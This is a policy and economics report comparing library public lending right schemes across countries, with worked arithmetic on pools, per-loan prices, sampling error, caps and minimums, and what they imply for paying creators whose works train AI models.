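# Usage-based payment for AI training data: the record of public lending right and the incentives for developers

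## What is paid for, who pays, and how the money is split

Usage-based remuneration pays creators according to how much other people use their work. Such payments have a long public record for books. About 35 countries pay authors because libraries lend or hold their books, under schemes called public lending right (PLR). Lawmakers, researchers and companies now want something similar for generative AI, whose developers train models on huge collections of text, music and images. *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a discussion paper published in November 2026 by the policy organisation Open Future, proposes collective payment in response to a European Commission consultation. It argues that individual licences can't cover most of the content that developers train on, even if the market for them works well.

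### Public lending right

Readers borrow library books for free, and without public lending right the author earns nothing from the loan. Parker (2018), in *The public lending right and what it does*, traces the idea of paying authors for loans to 1919, when the Nordic Authors' Association called on governments to compensate them. Denmark was the first country to do so. A 1946 amendment to the Danish Public Libraries Act gave Danish authors compensation for loans of their books (Koch, 1981). Norway followed in 1947 and Sweden in 1954. The United Kingdom legislated in 1979, after a twenty-year campaign by authors. European law recognised the right in 1992, which largely explains why most of today's schemes are European.

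Public lending right payments are modest. Richly's *Scoping Study on Public Lending Right* (2025), a survey for the World Intellectual Property Organization, puts the median payment in 2021 at about 12 US cents per inhabitant. Denmark paid far more, at $4.48. PLR International's *How to keep writing culture alive* (2026) gives an average cost of less than 90 eurocents per library user.

People who agree that authors should get this money disagree about what it pays for. The novelist Maureen Duffy, a veteran of the British campaign, put the authors' principle to Parker as "no use without payment". On that view PLR is a royalty, owed to authors whether or not lending reduces their sales. The international library federation IFLA prefers the word "compensation", which suggests payment for harm, but points out that nobody has proved the harm and that library loans may well advertise books. The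 distinction matters in practice because a payment for harm would require an estimate of lost sales, which the schemes in Richly's survey don't attempt. When they divide money among individual authors, they mostly base the shares on loans or on the books that libraries hold.

### The bill and the split

Any such scheme depends mainly on its charging base and its distribution key. The charging base is the quantity that sets the payer's total bill, such as revenue, the number of loans, or the measured influence of works on an AI model. The distribution key is the rule that splits the collected money among recipients. A scheme can use the same count for both, but it doesn't have to. According to Richly, Poland takes its PLR money from a gambling tax, sets the amount by the value of what libraries buy, and pays authors by loans. A Polish novelist whose loans double will therefore get a bigger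 share of a fund that stays the same size.

Often the money arrives as a pool, a sum that someone collects or grants for a period and then divides. The basic formula for dividing it is:

payment to recipient i = P × w(i)u(i) / Σ w(j)u(j)

Here P is the pool, u(i) is the measured use of recipient i's work, w(i) is a weight, and the sum runs over everyone with a claim on the pool. If all the weights are 1, each recipient's share of the money equals their share of the use.

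For example, three authors might share a pool of €12,000. Libraries lend the crime writer's books 700 times, the historian's 300 times and the poet's 100 times, but the poet's loans count double because she writes in a minority language. The weighted uses are 700, 300 and 200, or 1,200 in all, so the three get €7,000, €3,000 and €2,000. Without the double weight, the poet would get about €1,091. The extra €909 or so comes from the other two authors' shares, and the payer pays no more.

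The British scheme works roughly like this. The British Library, which runs it, divides the available funding by the estimated number of loans of registered books (it scales up from a sample of libraries), and the result is the "rate per loan". That sounds like a price, but it is only what the division leaves. The *PLR rate per loan consultation letter Scheme Year 2022 23* proposed a drop from 30.53 pence to 13.69 pence in a single year. It would be odd for an agreed price to move like that. A set fund produces such a drop easily when loans shoot up, as they presumably did once libraries reopened after the pandemic. (Richly's tables list British funding as dependent on the number of loans, which doesn't fit the letter.)

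In the other form there is no fixed pool. The payer owes a price, c, for each unit of use:

total bill = c × Σ u(j)

Dutch libraries pay for each loan. They must report the previous year's loans by 1 April, and a foundation, Stichting Leenrecht, invoices them in May. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, lists prices per loan of €0.1749 for a book, €0.2261 for an audiobook and €3.0816 for a work of art. These prices are set by a negotiating body in which libraries and rightsholders are equally represented under an independent chair. The foundation pools the money and splits it by distribution keys.

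The Dutch state uses the same calculation for school library loans. Staatscourant's *Overeenkomst vergoeding uitleningen schoolbibliotheken 2023–2025* (2024), an agreement in the official gazette, multiplies €0.166 per loan by an estimated 10.6 million loans to get €1,759,600 for 2023. For the two later years it adds a ceiling of €3.5 million. At the 2023 price, the state would reach that ceiling at about 21 million loans, and beyond that it would in effect fund a fixed pool.

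### Who gains when the count is too low

Suppose the count misses some of the loans. A price of €10 per weighted use gives the three authors the same starting payments as before, so the two forms can be compared.

| | Payer pays | Crime writer | Historian | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, correct count | €12,000 | €7,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| Pool, count misses half of all loans | €12,000 | €7,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
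| Pool, count misses half of the crime writer's loans | €12,000 | €4,941 | €4,235 | €2,824 |
| Price per unit, correct count | €12,000 | €7,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| Price per unit, count misses half of all loans | €6,000 | €3,500 | €1,500 | €1,000 |
| Price per unit, count misses half of the crime writer's loans | €8,500 | €3,500 | €3,000 | €2,000 |

With a fixed pool, the payer owes the same total whatever the count. An error that lowers one author's payment raises the others', so authors have reason to check each other's numbers. With a price per unit, the payer saves money on every use that goes uncounted. A Dutch library that did not report 10,000 book loans would save €1,749.

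Proposals for AI often take the second form. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for music generators. Each creator gets a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a royalty rate multiplied by the measured contribution of the creator's catalogue and by the platform's revenue. If the rate is 10 per cent, the measured contribution 2 per cent and the revenue €1 million, the royalty is €2,000. If the contribution is measured at 1 per cent instead, the platform saves €1,000. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a catalogue's true contribution from its measured one because the platform earns money from the true contribution but pays royalties on the measured one.

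A pool can also behave like a price per unit. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule under which a neutral third party ranks all the training examples by their influence on each piece of generated text, and the top k examples get equal shares of the money. Some of those examples cost the developer nothing, because copyright doesn't cover them or because the developer already owns or licenses them. No outside author receives the shares assigned to these examples.

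If the payer in the earlier example is a developer whose own archive has a measured use of 1,200, and that use counts in the denominator, the three authors divide €6,000 between them. If 600 units of measured use move from the authors to the archive, the authors divide €3,000. The pool is still €12,000 on paper, but the developer gains from every unit that moves. Whoever drafts such a scheme can remove this incentive by leaving cost-free data out of the denominator, so that the whole pool goes to outside creators whatever the measured use.

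### What "use" means for an AI model

When someone borrows a particular title from a library, a computer records the loan. With an AI model, "use" could mean at least four things, which don't always occur together.

Payment could be based on a work's presence in the training data, somewhat as ten PLR systems pay for the books that libraries hold in stock. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on music models, mentions two legal proposals that would also let the amount owed be set without a finer measure: a general payment for training on copyrighted works, and a lump sum based on the provider's revenue. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

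Retrieval is closer to a library loan than training is, because many AI products look up documents while they answer and a server can log each lookup. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) proposes applying the pool formula to these logs. The pool is the period's distributable revenue, and each access to a creator's content is weighted by the type of request and the number of bytes returned. Creators could check their share against the log, but the log does not cover what a model learned in training.

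Payment could also be based on resemblance between a work and an output, which is roughly what courts look for in infringement cases. But resemblance is an unreliable measure of what a work contributed. A model can produce a sentence that matches a book it never trained on, because writers often say similar things, and it can draw heavily on a textbook whose wording never appears in its answers. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support what the model said whether or not they were in the training data, from contributive sources, which must come from the training data and have played some part in the output. Some systems identify only resemblance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can list the training documents it represents as similar to its output,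 and states that the list does not show that those documents influenced the output.

Influence is the fourth meaning, and the one that payment in proportion to contribution requires: the work changed what the model produces.

### The ideal question, and why nobody can afford to answer it

Training data attribution is the family of methods that estimate how much each training example affected a model's output. The ideal behind them is a counterfactual question: what would the model have produced without this work? In symbols, for a work S and an output x,

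influence of S on x = L(x, model trained without S) − L(x, model trained on everything)

where L, the loss, is a number that is low when the model finds x likely. If the loss goes up when S is missing, S helped to produce x.

The direct way to measure a work's influence on a model is to train the model again without that work. *STRIDE* (2026) calls this the most rigorous approach but says it takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters and is very small by current standards, and a training set of only 1,024 short passages. The researchers removed 50 of the passages, one at a time. Because randomness in training can blur the effect of a single passage, they repeated the whole exercise with 50 random seeds and averaged the results, which took 2,550 training runs in total. Testing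 all 232,585 passages in the full dataset this way would take more than 11 million runs, and the results would apply only to that model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses retraining as a check, reports full retraining for only four test samples. Any payment based on influence will therefore rely on an estimate.

More computing power wouldn't solve every problem, though. Suppose two textbooks cover the same ground equally well. Removing either one barely changes the model, because it has learned the material from the other, but removing both makes it much worse. If each book is paid for according to how much the model worsens without it, each author gets almost nothing. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that scoring examples separately ignores the interactions between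 them. Influence scores are also measured in units of loss, and *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on a fair metric or on how to convert it into money.

### The parties

The rights in a book or song often belong to a publisher or record label rather than to the person who made it, so a payment to the rightsholder may not reach the creator. Rijo (2026) reports this concern about AI licences in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. PLR tends to favour creators, since every active scheme covers writers and only 13 pay book publishers.

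Payments often pass through one or more collective management organisations (CMOs), which license works or collect money for many rightsholders and distribute it. Stichting Leenrecht pays only bodies such as Lira for writers, PRO for publishers and Pictoright for visual artists, which then pay the people they represent. Administration along the whole chain took 11.6 per cent in 2025.

On the AI side, the developer trains and runs the model, and the user receives its output. An auditor makes the measurement or checks it. In Keating and colleagues' set-up, a third-party auditor makes the measurement, using its own copies of the authors' data, the model that produced the output, and the output.

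Most libraries do not pay for the loans they report. The state funds 32 of the 35 schemes Richly counted, so a librarian who undercounts saves the library nothing. Dutch libraries do pay, and they report their own loans, but they can reduce their bill only by lending less or filing a false return. An AI developer would pay and would also control the model being measured. Even if the third party has authentic data, its own choice of method, and the same model that served users, as Keating and colleagues assume, the developer still decides how to continue training that model before release, and the influence scores depend on the resulting parameters.

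## How library lending schemes count use and fund payments

Britain is the easiest country in which to trace how library loans become payments to authors, because the culture department, DCMS, explains the calculation each time it changes the rate per loan.

### How a British loan becomes a payment

Authors first have to register their books, edition by edition, and according to DCMS's *Public Lending Right explained* (2020) some don't. The scheme year runs from 1 July to 30 June. Over that year a sample of public library services sends the British Library its loans, title by title. The British Library then grosses up the sample, which means that it scales the counts to an estimate for the whole country, one region at a time:

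estimated loans of a book in a region = A × C / B

A is the number of times the region's sampled libraries lent the book, B is the number of loans of all books from those libraries, and C is the number of loans of all books from every public library in the region.

Suppose the sampled libraries in one region lend a novel 400 times and make 2 million loans altogether, while all the region's libraries make 10 million. The novel is credited with 400 × 10/2 = 2,000 loans in that region. The British Library adds up the estimated loans from every region. To set the rate per loan, it divides the money available by the total loans for all registered books, then adjusts the result for the limits on payments (nobody gets less than £1 or more than £6,600). DCMS's *Consultation on the Public Lending Right rate per loan* proposed a rate of 12.40 pence for 2024/25, at which the novel's 2,000 loans would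 earn £248.

Most library loans earn no payment. The British Library had £6.54 million to distribute for 2024/25, which at 12.40 pence per loan pays for about 53 million loans, out of a total of about 168 million given in the same consultation. The unpaid loans include those of unregistered books, those of books by authors who live outside the UK and the European Economic Area, and those that the payment limits exclude. Registered authors have no reason to object, since an unregistered author's share stays in the fund and raises the rate for everyone else.

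### Rarely borrowed books and the luck of the sample

In 2021/22 the sample covered 36 library authorities and 32.62 million loans, according to DCMS's *Consultation on technical amendments to the Public Lending Right Scheme* (2023). That is roughly a fifth of the national totals for later years, which is more than enough to estimate loans of a popular novelist's books but not of a book that hardly anyone borrows.

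To see why, suppose that readers across the country borrow a book N times in a year, and that each loan has the same independent chance f of falling in the sample. The number of sampled loans then averages fN, with a variance of f(1 − f)N. The estimate is the sampled number divided by f, so its standard error, as a fraction of the true number of loans, is:

relative standard error = √((1 − f) / (fN))

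With 100 loans and f = 0.2, the sample includes 20 loans on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Each sampled loan stands for five, so the standard error of the estimate is 20 loans, or 20 per cent. The author should get £12.40 but will typically be paid about £2.50 too much or too little. With 10,000 loans, the relative error drops to 2 per cent.

The British Library samples whole library authorities, though, and loans of an obscure book tend to cluster. If the loans come in blocks of k, and each block falls wholly inside or wholly outside the sample, the formula becomes:

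relative standard error = √(k(1 − f) / (fN))

If an author's 100 loans are spread evenly across ten libraries, the error is 63 per cent. If they all come from one library, as they might for a history of a single town, the error is 200 per cent. In one year out of five the author is credited with 500 loans and receives £62, and in the other four the author gets nothing. The estimate is correct on average, though it is wrong in any given year. Because the fund is fixed, the money this author misses goes to other authors. The same arithmetic would apply to a sample of an AI model's outputs.

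Rotating the sampling points used to spread this luck more widely. Until 2023 the British Library had to replace at least seven of its 30 sampling points every year, and outside Northern Ireland no point could stay in the sample for more than four years running. The *Public Lending Right Scheme 1982 (Commencement of Variations) (No. 2) Order 2023* (2023) removed both rules. It also allows the British Library to count every loan in the country, which would remove the need to estimate the total from a sample.

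According to DCMS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Lending Right Scheme 1982 (Commencement of Variations)* (2023), the old method had become hard to run because libraries were joining consortia and shared computer systems, which made it difficult to rotate authorities in and out of the sample. C, the total that the sample has to match, was also becoming less reliable. It came from an annual questionnaire to local authorities, and the response rate had fallen from 92 per cent in 2013/14 to around 45 per cent in 2021/22.

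Because the fund is fixed, an error in C changes payments only if it is proportionally larger in some regions than in others. For example, if C is too low only in Wales, authors with mostly Welsh readers lose money to other authors.

Of the 94 respondents to the question, 89 per cent agreed with the reform. The most common complaint was the burden on local authorities, for which DCMS's *Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right Changes 2023* (2023) gives the example of a few extra hours of work a year. DCMS expected fuller data to bring steadier earnings for authors of local interest, which is consistent with the formula, since the sampling error is zero when f = 1.

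But Britain doesn't seem to count all available library loans yet. Richly reports that it does, whereas DCMS's *Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right rate* (2026) still describes a representative sample that the British Library scales up. The department's account is more recent and comes from the body that approves the rate. If it is right, the sample no longer has to rotate, which could leave some authors worse off than under the old rules. If the sample never changed, a town historian whose local library was outside it would never be paid, whereas rotation would have given that library a chance of being included.

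### Authors who borrow their own books

If each sampled loan counts as five, an author who knows that a library is in the sample can increase their next payment by borrowing their own book there. At 12.40 pence a loan, borrowing it once adds about 62 pence.

Since 1982 the rules have limited how much an author can gain by repeatedly borrowing the same copy. They originally disregarded any loans of a single copy beyond twelve in a month at one sampling point. The 2023 order keeps a monthly limit and extends it to complete counts. If the limit is still twelve, an author who borrows and returns the same copy every two or three days for a year, making 144 loans, can add about £89 to their payment under sampling. Under a complete count the same loans would add about £18, because each would count only once, but the method would work at any library in the country.

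The limit applies to each copy, so an author with many friends and many copies could get round it, though the £6,600 maximum would still cap the payment. Rotation probably helped too, since an author could exploit any one library for four years at most, but DCMS gave administration and data quality as its reasons for dropping it.

None of these rules protects against a library that falsifies its figures. The 1982 rules instead let the administrator rely on what libraries reported. Not checking the figures is sensible in a scheme where libraries neither pay for loans nor receive anything for them beyond reimbursement of their reasonable costs.

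### Six years of British rates

The pandemic supplied something close to an experiment. Borrowing collapsed and recovered while the fund stayed where it was.

| Scheme year | Rate per loan | Fund | Change in paid loans implied by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 9.55p | | |
| 2020/21 | 11.26p | unchanged | −15% |
| 2021/22 | 30.53p | unchanged | −63% |
| 2022/23 | 13.69p | unchanged | +123% |
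| 2023/24 | 11.76p | £6.41m | not comparable |
| 2024/25 | 12.40p | £6.54m | −3% |

The last column is simple division. If the fund doesn't change and the rate goes from 11.26 to 30.53 pence, the number of loans that the fund pays for must have fallen by 63 per cent. (For 2023/24 the published fund figures may not be on the same basis as the year before.)

DCMS's *Public Lending Right Rate Per Loan for Payments* (2022) traces the jump in the 2021/22 rate to the national loan totals used to scale up the library sample. The sample ran from July 2021 to June 2022, when the strictest lockdowns were over, but the British Library scaled it using lockdown totals from April 2020 to March 2021, the most recent year available. The peak in the rate therefore reflects old data at least as much as borrowing that year. A couple of respondents told DCMS at the time that the totals were out of date and misleading,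 and asked it to use actual loans.

The smaller rise in 2020/21 is harder to explain. In the annex *Public Lending Right calculations and payments*, the government attributes it to lower borrowing at the sampled libraries. But if all borrowing at those libraries halves, so do A and B, and A × C / B stays the same. Something else must have changed too. Perhaps registered books made up a smaller share of loans, or the national totals had already started to drop.

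These changes had little effect on authors overall. The number who qualified for a payment was 20,911 in 2019/20, 20,475 in 2020/21 and 21,119 in 2021/22. DCMS expected the 30.53 pence rate to have minimal effect on the distribution of earnings, with payments in each band close to those of previous years. This is what should happen if estimated loans fall by about the same proportion for everyone.

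Individual authors could still receive less. The Freelance's *Public lending and the plague* collected reports from several children's non-fiction writers whose payments had dropped significantly. These few reports can't establish how common such drops were, but they are compatible with the department's figures, because the number of authors in each payment band can stay the same while different people move in and out of it.

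If the government had instead owed 11.26 pence for each estimated loan, its bill for 2021/22 would have fallen from a little over £6 million to about £2.2 million. Authors would have lost nearly £4 million, in large part because a set of national totals was a year out of date. Because the fund was fixed, the error from those totals mostly cancelled out.

Over a longer period, too, the number of loans has had very little to do with the size of the UK fund for authors. WritersServices' *UK library borrowing habits are good news for writers* (2003) reported 382 million library loans in 2002, down by nearly 119 million in five years. Over the same period, lobbying by the Society of Authors and others helped to raise the fund from £4.5 million to £6.2 million. By 2024/25 loans had fallen by more than half, to about 168 million, but the fund was slightly larger, at £6.54 million. The government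 sets the fund as part of the British Library's budget in a periodic spending review, according to DCMS's *Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right Changes 2023* (2024).

This stability also means the fund doesn't rise with inflation. Ten of the 14 respondents to that consultation asked for more money, arguing that the fund had barely grown in over a decade. The government replied that the fund's size was appropriate.

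The British figures can't show how a payer behaves when its bill depends on use, because no British library or ministry could have saved money on PLR by lending fewer registered books.

### Loans, copies, purchases and pages

Library lending schemes most commonly base payments on loans. Richly counts 23 schemes that do this, ten that pay according to the books libraries hold, and two that pay a flat fee per creator. The choice of measure can affect an author's payment more than the number of people who read the book.

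Take a thriller and a regional history. Libraries hold 40 copies of each. Readers borrow the thriller 1,600 times and the history 400 times. The thriller has 300 pages and the history 600. Thrillers wear out, so libraries buy 30 new copies of the thriller this year and only ten of the history. If the two authors share €1,000, they get:

| Distribution key | Thriller | Regional history |
|---|---|---|
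| Loans | €800 | €200 |
| Copies held | €500 | €500 |
| Copies bought this year | €750 | €250 |
| Copies held × pages | €333 | €667 |

Critics usually object that payment by loans mirrors the book market, with the most money going to authors who already sell well. It also pays nothing for reference books that readers may consult but can't take home. Richly reports that authors tend to like it anyway because it rests on the principle that each use of their work deserves payment.

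Australia, Canada and New Zealand pay for the books that libraries hold. The librarian's decision to buy and keep a book determines the payment, and a reference work or a book that nobody opens earns as much as a novel. Richly mentions that many books in library collections are neither borrowed nor consulted, and that the price of an expensive reference work may already allow for library use.

Paying by stock count also becomes harder over time, because libraries keep adding books and either the fund grows every year or the payment per book shrinks. Australia limits this problem by paying only living authors. Loan counts fall on their own as readers lose interest in most books, and to some extent copy counts do too. The National Library of New Zealand's *Public Lending Right for New Zealand Authors* describes copy counts that rise for two or three years after publication and then fall by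 up to 30 per cent a year, with faster falls for children's books because children wear them out.

Where payment depends on the number of copies libraries hold, the equivalent of borrowing your own book is donating copies. The New Zealand page acknowledges that authors could raise their count this way, but says it is "not likely to be cost-effective". Arithmetic supports this. If 30 per cent of donated copies disappear each year, each copy lasts for about 3.3 yearly counts on average, so donating pays only if the annual payment per copy exceeds 30 per cent of what the copy cost the author.

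France funds its scheme according to how many books libraries buy and how many users they register. Booksellers and other suppliers pay 6 per cent of the pre-tax public price of each book they sell to a lending library, so a €20 book brings in €1.20. The state adds €1.50 for each registered library user, or €1 for each user of a university library. In return for the suppliers' payments, the same law capped discounts to libraries at 9 per cent, which let independent bookshops compete for library orders. A copy that readers borrow a hundred times brings in no more than one that stays on the shelf. But purchases are much easier to verify than most measures of use, because each sale leaves an invoice and both the supplier and the library can declare it to SOFIA, the French collecting society.

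Only Denmark counts pages, and it also counts the copies in libraries. The last row of the table shows a simplified version of such a rule. Page count is a crude measure of the labour in a book and favours long books, so poets and picture-book authors would do badly if a scheme used it with no other adjustment.

Evidence on the cost of counting loans is limited. The method is reputed to be expensive because someone has to match millions of loans to authors, and Richly notes that this expense may reduce what authors receive. Richly also found that the published administrative costs of different schemes could not be reliably compared. Better software has weakened the objection about cost in countries with computerised libraries, but it still applies in countries where, as IFLA points out, libraries may not have even a digital catalogue.

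### The first formula tends to stay

Countries seem to keep the distribution system they first choose. Richly writes that there is "not a single known case" of a country that substantially changed its system after installing it.

This is a strong claim, and it depends heavily on the word "substantially". Richly surveyed current laws, the websites of administering bodies and the recollections of the people who run the schemes, and could have missed an old reform in a small country. Most of the changes that Richly and DCMS describe did not alter the distribution key. Britain added audiobooks in 2014 and remote loans of e-books in 2018, which let new people share in the fund, but it kept dividing the money by loans. Its sample grew from 16 sampling points in 1982 to 30, and the law took 41 years to permit a complete count of loans. Estonia enlarged its fund after a government study of actual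 lending, and payments rose from €123,000 in 2021 to €500,000 in 2022 and €1.5 million for loans made in 2023.

A likely reason is that the pool formula divides a fixed total, so any new key takes money from some authors and gives it to others. In the example above, a switch from loans to copies would cost the thriller writer €300, who would know this before the vote. A larger fund leaves no author worse off, and although a more accurate sample would reduce some authors' payments, few of them could tell in advance.

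Richly adds that the original choices often depended on what was practical and affordable at the time. A country that adopted a stock count in the 1970s because it had no computerised loan records may therefore still use one. An AI payment scheme could also be left with an outdated method if lawmakers wrote today's attribution methods into law, and those methods are changing much faster than library catalogues did.

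### Who pays, and what the EU court requires

Governments pay for most schemes, and in many countries a minister alone decides the amount. Richly lists 13 countries where funding depends directly on loans. The true number may be lower, because the list includes Britain, where the government sets the total and loans only determine how it is divided. Other countries tie the money to library budgets. Latvia reserves 10 per cent of what libraries spend on acquisitions, and Poland aims for 5 per cent.

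A fixed grant protects authors when libraries close but weakens their position in later negotiations. Without statistics on use, their organisations have little evidence to support a request for an increase, and some grants have gone for very long periods without adjustment for inflation. In Estonia, new data on use made the old amount hard to defend, although they did not automatically determine the new one.

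EU law limits how far a government can separate authors' pay from library use. Belgium used to calculate that pay solely as a flat annual amount per registered library borrower. VEWA, an association of educational and scientific authors, challenged this, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive on lending rights did not allow it.

The Belgian formula was flawed because it did not account for how many books each borrower took out. Two towns with 1,000 registered borrowers each would generate the same payment even if borrowers in one town took out two books a year each (2,000 loans) and those in the other took out 50 each (50,000 loans).

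The court didn't require a price per loan, however. It accepted that public lending isn't commercial, so the payment need not match a market value and may be a flat rate. Governments may also consider their own cultural aims. But the payment must allow authors an adequate income, can't be purely symbolic, and should reflect how far libraries make works available. Richly lists the criteria as the number of libraries, the size of their collections, and the numbers of borrowers and loans.

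The ruling gives no formula for weighing those four numbers, so a lump sum that a ministry sets after looking at them would probably comply. Compliance has been uneven. Belgium issued a new decree in 2012, and its funding now takes account of loans and stock. Luxembourg still charges a flat fee for each cardholder who borrows at least once a year, although its collecting society is discussing a reassessment. Austria, Italy and Slovakia pay flat amounts that they don't regularly adjust to data on use.

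### Libraries that have a bill to lower

In the Netherlands, Luxembourg and parts of Belgium, individual libraries pay. In Spain, the municipalities and other bodies that run the libraries pay. PLR International thinks the money should not come out of library budgets and treats the Dutch arrangement as a rare exception.

These are the closest library equivalent to an AI developer who pays by use. Such a developer can cut its bill by training on free data. Readers can't easily be persuaded to borrow only out-of-copyright books, but a library may be able to move the lending to an institution that doesn't have to pay.

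European law lets governments exempt certain categories of library from these payments, and they usually exempt those that serve schools or people with disabilities. Belgium exempts educational, scientific and healthcare institutions. Spain exempts libraries in the educational system and municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. So if a Spanish town moves its children's books from the public library to the local school, it owes less even though the same children can still borrow them.

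Some libraries are left out of the loan count, but their lending is still paid for. In Germany and Austria, for example, separate agreements cover payment for lending by school libraries.

Richly's table of exemptions lists Dutch school libraries as not exempt, but the Dutch state would have had little reason to sign a separate agreement on school library loans if those libraries were already paying like the others. As long as the state's bill is below the ceiling, when a book loan moves from the public library to a school that the agreement covers, the public library saves 17.49 cents, the state pays 16.6 cents, and the rightsholders lose less than a cent. If there were no agreement and the school owed nothing, the rightsholders would lose the full 17.49 cents.

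The incentive doesn't prove that libraries acted on it. They have good reasons unrelated to fees to put books in schools, chiefly that children are there. A rise in school lending wouldn't show whether a library wanted to reach more children or to save 17 cents a loan. Separating the two motives would require comparing places where the library pays the fees on its own loans with similar places where someone else pays them.

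Use can move out of a payment scheme for reasons unrelated to payment, as Britain's public lending right (PLR) scheme shows. The scheme excludes school libraries and volunteer-run libraries that the local authority has removed from its statutory provision. When a council hands a branch over to volunteers on those terms, the branch's loans no longer count towards PLR, even though the council never paid for PLR.

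The clearest evidence that payers try to narrow what they pay for comes from governments. In 2006 and 2007 the EU court ruled against Italy, Portugal, Spain and Ireland because they had exempted all or practically all of the libraries open to the public. Ireland's exemption covered every public, educational and academic institution that the public could enter. These countries recognised the lending right in law, but almost nobody owed anything under it. They may have wanted to protect library budgets more than to deprive authors, but the effect on authors was the same. All four could avoid payment without miscounting loans because they decided which loans counted.

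## Caps, minimum payments and cultural weighting in library lending schemes

Britain's public lending right scheme pays an author at most £6,600 a year, so an author whose books are borrowed a million times receives the same as one whose books are borrowed 54,000 times. Rules that weaken the link between loans and payment are common. Richly found that in most countries both measured use and social and cultural criteria affect how the money is divided, and that the social and cultural criteria sometimes matter more.

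### Caps

The British Library's guide for authors, *Public Lending Right (PLR)*, gives a yearly cap of £6,600, as does *BIM50755*, a page in the manual of the British tax authority, HMRC. Richly's figure of £6,000 is probably older. At 12.40 pence per loan, an author reaches the cap with about 53,200 loans. Ireland's cap is €1,000, which takes about 12,900 loans at 7.75 cents each.

The crime writer, the historian and the poet in the earlier example have weighted uses of 700, 300 and 200, which earn them €7,000, €3,000 and €2,000 from the €12,000 pool. If nobody may receive more than €5,000, the crime writer loses €2,000, which is shared between the other two. They now have €7,000 for their 500 units of use, so each unit earns €14 instead of €10. The historian gets €4,200 and the poet €2,800.

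In general, the administrator looks for the rate r at which the capped payments use up the pool:

Σ min(r × w(i)u(i), K) = P

K is the cap, and the other symbols mean what they did in the pool formula. A lower cap limits payments to more authors. With a cap of €4,000, the higher rate would push the historian over the limit too, and all three authors would receive €4,000 each, regardless of how often their books were borrowed.

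If the payer owes a price per unit instead, the same cap helps only the payer. At €10 a unit, the crime writer's payment still drops to €5,000, but the other two are paid the same as before and the total bill falls from €12,000 to €10,000.

Capping the payment to a single bestselling British author has little effect on everyone else's rate. An author with a million loans would earn £124,000 without a cap. The cap returns £117,400 of that to the fund, which adds about 0.2 pence to the rate on about 53 million paid loans. An author with 2,000 loans gains about £4. The total effect depends on how far the most popular authors' uncapped earnings would exceed the cap, which the published payment bands don't show.

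Caps also give authors less reason to check the count. A British author with 100,000 loans would still receive £6,600 if a counting error missed almost half of them. According to Richly, authors generally accept caps, even when caps reduce their own payments, though the study gives no figures for this.

### Minimum payments

A threshold has the opposite effect, because it takes money from the authors whose books are borrowed least. Richly argues for one on the grounds that tiny payments dilute the fund without helping anyone. The British threshold of £1 does little to prevent such payments, since an author reaches it with only nine loans.

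Canada's minimum payment is C$50. The Public Lending Right Commission's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) counts 1,999 authors who earned something that year but fell short of the minimum. Even if each had missed it by only a cent, the rule would have withheld less than C$100,000 from a budget of C$14.8 million. It reduced the number of payments by about a tenth, so its main effect is probably to reduce paperwork.

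Australia has two tests for payment. A book earns nothing unless public libraries hold an estimated 50 copies of it, according to the Public Lending Right Committee's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), and a recipient must be owed at least A$100, according to the Office for the Arts' *Australian Lending Right Schemes*. Under the first test, an author with ten books at 49 copies each gets nothing for 490 copies, while an author with one book at 50 copies gets A$115. If two people wrote that one book and split the royalties equally, neither would be paid, because each would be owed only A$57.50.

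### Sliding scales

Canada reduces payments as a title ages. The formula, from the Public Lending Right Program's *How Payments Work*, is:

payment per title = hit rate × number of libraries where found × contributor's share × time adjustment

The "hit rate" was C$61.47 in 2024–25, and a title can score at most eight hits. Extra copies and loans don't raise the payment. A title earns the full rate for roughly the first five years after registration, 80 per cent for the next five, 70 per cent for the five after that, and 50 per cent until year 25, when payments stop. A sole author's new novel that scores all eight hits earns C$491.76 a year, and an old one earns about half that. If the hit rate stayed the same and libraries kept the novel throughout, it would earn about C$8,600 over 25 years, just over half of it in the first ten.

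The programme justifies the 25-year limit as fairness to new titles and creators. When the limit took effect in 2018–19, it removed 19,692 titles, and the average payment rose from C$556 to C$712. Most of that rise came from a 26 per cent increase in the budget that year. The number of paid titles fell by 13 per cent, which on its own would have raised the average payment per title by about 15 per cent.

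Australia's scale depends on the number of copies. In the Australian Government's *Public Lending Right Scheme (Payment Rates) Modification 2025* (2025), the arts minister's department presents the scale as a way to direct money to emerging and mid-career authors. The rates for 2024–25 do very little of that:

| Copies of a book in libraries | Author's payment per copy |
|---|---|
| First 1,500 | A$2.30 |
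| 1,501 to 2,000 | A$2.32 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | A$2.35 |
| 10,001 to 60,000 | A$2.24 |
| More than 60,000 | A$1.75 |

If the rates work like tax brackets, a debut with 1,000 copies earns A$2,300 and a bestseller with 12,000 earns A$27,890, slightly more per copy. A book needs almost 17,000 copies before its average rate falls below the debut's. The department also mentions the more modest aim of fitting a growing number of claims into the budget, and the rates suit that aim better. The Australian Government's *Public Lending Right Scheme (Payment Rates) Modification 2026* (2026) replaced these rates in May 2026.

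### Flat sums, social funds and the value of a contribution

Some schemes set aside part of the money and divide it equally among creators, so that even an author with few loans gets a basic amount. Others put part of it into a fund for pensions or grants. Applied to the same three authors, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Crime writer | Historian | Poet | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted use only | €7,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 | – |
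| Cap of €5,000 | €5,000 | €4,200 | €2,800 | – |
| Minimum payment of €2,500 | €8,400 | €3,600 | €0 | – |
| 30% in equal flat sums | €6,100 | €3,300 | €2,600 | – |
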